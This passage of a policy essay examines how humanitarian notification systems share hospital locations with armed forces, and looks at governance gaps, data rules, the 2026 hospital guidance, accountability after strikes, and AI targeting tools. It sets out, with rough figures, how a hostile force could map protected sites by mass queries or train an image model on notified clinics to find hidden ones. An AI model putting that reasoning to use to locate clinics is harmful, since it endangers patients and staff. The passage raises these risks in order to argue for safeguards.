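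The system is vulnerable to a hostile force that asks about every location. If it warned of any site within 100 metres, about 5,000 well-placed questions would cover a city of 100 square kilometres. OCHA could cap the number of questions even though it could not read them, but the cap would have to be high enough for real campaigns. American forces, for example, struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. At a limit of 500 questions a day, a hostile force could map the whole city in ten days.

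Crews also need to check whether a site is protected when they have no connection. The gunship crew over Kunduz could not readily use their own military's database, and a system that depended on a UN server would be even harder for them to use. Private checking looks more suitable for strikes that a headquarters plans days ahead, used alongside a downloaded list of large, well-known hospitals.

### Who sets the rules

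Bebbington and colleagues concluded that notification systems have no governance system. They held 17 interviews and five focus groups between March and July 2021. The participants were mostly humanitarians and came largely from the United States, Europe and the Middle East, and the sample was not meant to be representative. Humanitarians would surely have known of a governing body if there had been one, so this finding is more reliable than anything the study could establish about how armies treat the data.

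The study's eight main challenges also include data and its use, and disagreement over who belongs in the systems. Its suggested improvements include a more trusted intermediary, more involvement of local organisations, and standards for judging whether a system works. Without those standards, nobody can tell whether a change like the map check made hospitals safer.

The lack of a governing body became a practical problem in 2025, when the US government closed USAID. The agency had run some of the notification systems, and no outside body had the authority to decide what should happen to the locations it held. No part of the UN is an obvious fit for this role either. Chatham House notes that no UN work stream deals specifically with protecting medical care in war, though some, such as the monitoring of grave violations against children, touch on it.

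A common format would be an easier place to start. In *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict*, CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the military, describes a prototype system that would make notifications more consistent and easier for armed forces to load into their own software. Fewer notifications would get lost on the way to the planners, but a hostile force could load the list just as easily.

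#### Rules on data responsibility

Aid agencies have general rules for handling data. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the heads of the UN's aid agencies and the main NGO networks, revised its guidance on data responsibility in 2023. The guidance covers non-personal as well as personal data, and bases sensitivity on how likely and how severe the harm from exposing the data would be in a particular place. OCHA's 2021 guidelines give the example of medical facilities. Sharing their locations can endanger patients and staff in a war but is usually harmless after a natural disaster. In each emergency, agencies are supposed to agree which data is sensitive and who may see it, assess the risks before collecting or sharing it, and record what goes wrong.

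These rules are sensible for a registration database or a survey, but they are poorly suited to notification, which consists of sending sensitive data to the people fighting. They also guide aid agencies, not the armies that receive the data. They may be most useful before any data is sent, when a belligerent makes its demands. An agency that has to justify each item it shares has grounds to resist excessive demands, such as the Saudi-led coalition's demand for every passenger's phone number.

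The ICRC's 2015 rules on personal data protection are stricter. Staff must have a specified purpose for processing data, may not keep it indefinitely, and must meet conditions before passing it on. An independent commission oversees compliance. But the rules cover only data about identifiable people. On a typical notification form, they would protect the name and phone number of a hospital's contact person but not the hospital's coordinates, even with 100 patients inside. An organisation that relied on privacy law alone would therefore protect the contact details more carefully than the coordinates, although the coordinates are more dangerous.

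### The 2026 guidance on hospitals

Governments have recently tried to agree on better practice themselves. Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched the Global IHL Initiative with the ICRC to revive political support for the laws of war, and 118 states had joined by mid-August 2026, according to the initiative's website, Humanity in War. One of the initiative's seven workstreams dealt with hospitals and produced an outcome document, which ICRC's *A collective step forward* (2026) introduced on 12 November.

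The document does not bind states. ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) describes the initiative's texts as guidance for turning political commitment into action. *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025), written during the talks, explains that the aim was to make existing rules better known and better applied through practical recommendations. A state that disregards a recommendation does not break any new law, but the Geneva Conventions behind it still apply.

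Under the good practices that states had offered by then, armed forces would gather more information about hospitals. Rao and Breitegger list setting up a platform to learn from health authorities how medical supplies travel, identifying alternative supply routes, and mapping the water and electricity systems that hospitals depend on, so that military operations don't cut hospitals off. This would move some of the work from aid groups to the forces doing the fighting, which IHL makes responsible for it.

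The same map shows a force which supply routes to block if it wants to close a hospital without attacking it. Rao and Breitegger describe wards that shut because checkpoints had stopped medicines and equipment. Officials objected that an X-ray machine or the pillars for a field clinic might have a military use. The practices Rao and Breitegger list do not limit who may hold the maps or for how long. Such limits would be worth adding, since the recommendations are aimed at governments that are at least willing to discuss them.

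It is unclear whether states will act on the guidance. In May 2026 the ICRC, WHO and MSF jointly urged governments to promote the workstream's outcome and write the protection of health care into military doctrine. ICRC's *Drawing humanity's red line* (2026) announces a conference in Jordan on 7 December where states are to make commitments. The precedent is discouraging. After the Security Council's 2016 resolution on health care, the Secretary-General's recommendations in United Nations (2016) also covered practical measures and accountability, but Maon says that states have mostly ignored the Council's request for practical steps. She wants "fewer non-binding commitments" and would judge the new recommendations by what happens to hospitals.

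### Whether notification should lead to punishment

The Syrian hospitals that joined the UN's list were counting on somebody to investigate any attack on them, but OCHA's guidance did not cover investigations. After a strike, OCHA told the parties to the conflict and asked them to investigate, which meant asking the likely attacker to investigate itself.

People who want to tie notification to accountability argue that the data deters nobody unless strikes on notified sites have consequences. Bebbington and colleagues' study lists a better response to such strikes as its first improvement, and Gillard also concludes that violations must have consequences for the perpetrators. In this view, an aid group that takes the risk of revealing where its patients are should at least get a promise that any strike will be followed up.

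The opposing argument is that notification exists to help armed forces obey the law, and will stop working if they see it as a way of collecting evidence against them. OCHA cautioned against treating the Syrian system as a "protection tool". If every entry could be used as evidence in court, a government may refuse to receive any, and an aid group known to supply prosecutors may lose its visas. Russia left the system soon after the Board's report, even though the Board had not named it as responsible, which makes the worry look reasonable.

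How much this matters depends on which recipients would leave. If a force that bombs hospitals deliberately left, an aid group would lose little protection, and mainly the evidence that later emails would have created. It would lose more if a force left that usually spares hospitals but is secretive about its operations. Such a force might accept a list but refuse any arrangement that obliged it to open its target files. Its mistakes are also the kind it could correct, so a hospital would be worse off if it stopped reading the list.

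Maon doubts that criminal trials can do what either side of this argument expects of them, because courts cannot reach the required standard of proof without secret military files. She also warns that a government can use an investigation as an alibi, pointing to the process instead of a result. Armies that investigate their own conduct are not independent, so she wants outside involvement from judges, commissions or international bodies, and access to the findings for victims.

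Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which Maon calls the only accountability mechanism that an IHL treaty provides. It generally needs the consent of the states involved to investigate. MSF asked for a Commission inquiry after the 2015 Kunduz strike, but the United States and Afghanistan did not agree, so the American military's own investigation remained the main official account.

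It seems better for OCHA to run the list and keep a dated record of what it sent, and for a separate body to examine every strike on a hospital, whether or not the hospital was on the list. Investigating only strikes on listed sites would give attackers another reason to treat the rest as legitimate targets. Covering every strike would also supply the missing figures on unlisted hospitals.

#### The first hours after a strike

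A set procedure could begin before anyone argues about blame. Maon writes that MSF has been able to keep hospitals open in war zones when it had simple arrangements with the warring parties, including hotlines. Neither MSF at Kunduz nor World Central Kitchen in Gaza had a direct line to the people controlling the aircraft.

Next, the force would preserve its radio recordings, video and access logs, and say within a few days whether the site was on its own no-strike list and whether one of its crews fired. It could answer both questions without revealing a source or a method. If the site was on the list and one of its crews fired, that suggests a fault between the headquarters and the crew, or a decision to attack anyway. If the site was never on the list but OCHA holds an acknowledgement, that suggests a fault in the liaison office. Until the force answers, OCHA could stop sending it new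 entries from any group that asked for a pause.

Maon also proposes that only the highest level of command should authorise action affecting a medical facility. This rule would have forced someone to look again in some of the Gaza cases. It helps only if the people firing know that the building is a hospital, so it depends on the same records reaching them.

### What carries over to AI tools

Some of these safeguards work better in software than in an emailed spreadsheet. A targeting program can use expiry dates to warn that data is old and access logs to record overrides, which might have helped at Minab. It can also answer a question about one address without showing a map of everyone nearby. A commander planning a strike on a warehouse needs to know how many people are in the next building, but not where the rest of the city is sheltering.

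Whoever runs the software can override these controls, so an armed force that wants to find civilians can switch off the warnings, copy the data and delete the logs. Chatham House's *IHL is not enough* concedes that armies and armed groups with no wish to comply with the law will not be persuaded to adopt measures to protect health care. Against a hostile recipient, the only reliable safeguard is not to send the data, though a dated record of what it received may help to prosecute someone later. Aid groups should therefore be slower to contribute to a live map of displaced people than to a list of large hospitals.

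AI also adds a problem that the older rules did not anticipate. A developer could use a list of notified clinics as labelled examples to train an image-recognition model. With satellite pictures of 50 underground clinics, the model could learn the signs they share, such as vents, generators and fresh vehicle tracks. It might then find clinics that had never told anyone where they were.

A model for finding unlisted clinics would not have to be very accurate. In an invented example, a province has 100,000 buildings and caves, 30 of them unlisted clinics, and the model finds 24 of the 30 while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everything else. Of the roughly 1,024 sites it flagged, about one in 43 would be a clinic. A force with drones could check them all within weeks. If it bombed them without checking, it would hit mostly homes and workshops.

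A clinic that refuses to share its location can still be exposed if a targeting model is trained on the locations of clinics that agreed, even though its staff had no part in the decision to share. Purpose limits should forbid recipients to train targeting models on notified sites, and aid groups should consider the danger to other clinics when they decide whether to share. Expiry dates help little here, because deleting the list would not remove what a model had already learned from it.
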